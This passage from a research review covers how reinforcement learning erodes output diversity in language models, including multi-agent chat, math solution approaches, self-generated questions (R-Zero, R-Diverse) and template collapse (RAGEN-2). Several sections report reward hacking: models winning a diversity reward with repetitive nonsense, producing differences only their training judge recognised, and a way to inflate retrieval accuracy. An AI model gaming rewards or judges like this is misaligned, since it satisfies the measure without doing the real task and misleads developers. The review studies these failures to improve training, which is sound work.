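leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite. Here s_recent is the candidate's similarity to the previous two rounds and to the other copies' current messages, and s_start is its similarity to the first three rounds. The researchers applied GRPO to each group of six, without dividing by the standard deviation, and penalised the model for moving away from its original version.

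Suppose five of six candidate messages continue the conversation sensibly and have a similarity of 0.8 on both measures, while the sixth is gibberish with a similarity of 0.1. Each sensible message gets a reward of ln 0.2, or −1.61, and the gibberish gets ln 0.9, or −0.11. The average reward is −1.36, so the gibberish has an advantage of +1.25 and each sensible message has an advantage of −0.25.

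Training raised cross-run diversity by 0.26, the only statistically significant gain in that measure among the thirteen interventions. Within-run diversity rose by 0.40 when measured from the first ten rounds. Measured from rounds 11 to 20, the gain was only 0.09 and no longer significant, because the model had moved a long way at the start and then mostly stopped exploring.

The transcripts explain both results. In one run, the models repeated "next" and "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with fragments of code. In another, they kept using the word "mathematical". Each run had its own repetitive nonsense, so the runs were far apart. Phi-4's nonsense at high temperature was random, which made separate runs look alike.

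The reward did not depend on whether a message made sense. A message could differ from the earlier conversation by introducing a new and coherent idea, but there are far more ways to differ by writing nonsense, and they are easier to find. Repetition should have lowered the reward, because the formula compares each message with the last two rounds, but the advantage compares only the six candidates written at the same moment. Once all six are equally repetitive nonsense, subtracting their average cancels this reduction, and there is no sensible message among them to reinforce. The penalty for moving away from the original model could have prevented this, but it was evidently too weak.

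A quality test like the one in DARLING's reward would remove the incentive. Fu and colleagues could score diversity only among successful attempts at household tasks, but a conversation without a goal has no successes, so a developer would need another measure of quality, such as a judge of coherence.

The researchers note that other reward functions, penalties or training procedures might work better. They tested only one reward, on one small model, in three runs.

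### Aimless talk and agents with work to do

A more general objection is that few people need agents to chat without a purpose. Kong and colleagues deliberately left out the topic so that it would not constrain the conversation, and they say they did not test whether groups of models can make discoveries. An agent that repairs software or runs experiments receives error messages and results that no model in the group wrote. These give it new information and sometimes a reason to abandon its approach.

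The study came closest to this when the researchers inserted an unrelated passage every 30 rounds. The conversations shifted briefly, then returned to their narrow range. Unlike a failed experiment, an irrelevant passage gives a model no reason to change direction, and the system did not store these passages in the agents' memories. A better test would keep the topic the same and give some groups real results to respond to and others only each other's messages.

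Outside feedback does not guarantee variety either, since Claude's research agents converged on a few methods despite having experimental results.

### Different wording, same method

Limiting a diversity reward to correct answers rules out nonsense, but a model can still earn the reward by rewording one method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in mathematics in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or view it from a different perspective, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. They treat differences in wording, notation or layout as superficial.

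Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of solutions, with two people labelling each pair. The two agreed on 64 pairs (80%). GPT-5.2, which the researchers then used to sort solutions on a larger scale, matched the final labels 85% of the time. Its labels differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the two people agreed.

Common measures of diversity, such as overlap in wording or distance in meaning, often did not match these labels. One reason is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text, such as the given conditions and the final answer, whatever their approach. In the median problem, 61% of the words overlapped. Another reason is that light changes in wording or notation could make two solutions with the same approach look further apart than two with different approaches. The measures usually distinguished sets with one approach from sets with two,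 but were much less reliable at distinguishing two from three.

The researchers then trained two Qwen2.5 models with methods that reward surface differences. The table gives the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions to the same problem.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Reward for different meanings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
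| Reward for different wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Reward for different equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

None of the rewards kept the variety of the untrained model, and with the larger model all three did worse than plain GRPO. The reward for different wording made wording more varied during training, but 81% of that gain came from greater variation between solutions that used the same approach.

Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding different approaches directly. An open Qwen model acted as judge and grouped the correct solutions by approach, and each solution earned a bonus of

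1/√n,

where n is the number of solutions in its group. If seven of eight correct solutions share an approach, they each earn 0.38 and the eighth earns 1.

The number of approaches fell by 18% during training according to the Qwen judge, and by 38%, to 1.43, according to GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training. The latter figure was lower than with plain GRPO. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learnt to produce differences that only the Qwen judge recognised. The gap between the judges supports this, but the reward was not very successful even by the Qwen judge's count. Three versions of it ended with 1.66 to 1.79 approaches, compared with 1.70 for GRPO. Lee and colleagues tested these rewards only on the smaller model, so a larger model or a better judge might give different results.

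Developers who use a judge in training should therefore measure the outcome with a different judge, and check both judges against human labels. The effort could be worthwhile, because the researchers found that among sets with the same number of solutions, those that covered more approaches gave better results with voting and with two other ways of using several attempts.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found a similar problem in creative writing, where stories became less varied in their emotional arcs and types of opening even when developers used training methods designed to preserve diversity.

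### Old questions in a new form

Surface measures can also hide repetition when a model writes its own training problems. In the R-Zero method, one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver's most common answer makes up half of its attempts, because such a question is hard but not too hard for the Solver. The Challenger loses reward if a question's wording resembles others in the same batch.

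In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty fell during training while the questions became more repetitive. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the Challenger can return to questions from earlier rounds of training. It also compares only wording. A question about chickens and rabbits with 20 heads and 56 legs is worded differently from one about motorbikes and cars with 20 vehicles and 56 wheels, but both require solving the same two equations.

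Their remedy, R-Diverse, has a code-writing model translate each question into a short program that would solve it, with names such as "chickens" replaced by variables. It then compares the programs' meanings with those of all the questions it has stored from earlier rounds. The added penalty is

½ · max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, a − 0.25),

where m is the similarity to the closest old question and a is the average similarity to all of them. A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 loses 0.25, half of the most it could earn for being suitably difficult.

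To check the result, the researchers had GPT-4o decide whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier questions. Over five rounds of training, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% with R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% with R-Diverse. Duplicates become more likely as old questions accumulate, so even a small fall is encouraging, although more than half of the new questions were still duplicates.

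The Solver also kept improving for longer with R-Diverse. With a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, R-Zero's average score on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five, close to the untrained model's 42.6%. R-Diverse reached 52.6% after five rounds. It reached 49.6% without the memory of old questions and 50.5% without the comparison of programs, so both parts seem to help. Some of the memory's benefit comes from letting the Solver practise old questions.

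The same check, which compares each new task with the whole training history by the steps needed to solve it instead of its wording, could be useful for other agents that generate their own tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that translation into code may not work for subjects that are hard to formalise.

### Varied responses that ignore the task

An agent can also give varied responses that have little to do with what it has been asked. *RAGEN-2* (2026) calls this template collapse and detects it by dividing the entropy of an agent's reasoning Z into two parts:

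H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(X; Z),

where X is the task. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the task stays the same. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the task.

Suppose an agent faces eight equally common tasks and has eight stock responses. If it picks a response at random whatever the task, the conditional entropy is 3 bits and the mutual information is zero. If it always gives each task its own response, the conditional entropy is zero and the mutual information is 3 bits. Total entropy is 3 bits in both cases, so it can't be used to tell an agent that ignores its tasks from one that responds to them. Conditional entropy is a worse measure of diversity, because it is higher for the agent that ignores its tasks.

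During training, mutual information fell well before the agents' success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high, so a developer who watched only entropy would have missed the problem. The agents' reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments. *RAGEN-2* treats this as a further sign of templates, but an agent that has become more efficient would also write less.

The paper estimates mutual information through retrieval accuracy, which is how often one can identify the right task from the reasoning alone. With eight tasks, random guessing would be right one time in eight. If accuracy falls towards that level while entropy stays high, the variety is probably not helping the agent respond to its tasks. Retrieval accuracy would make a poor reward, though, because an agent could raise it by repeating the task's wording at the start of its reasoning.
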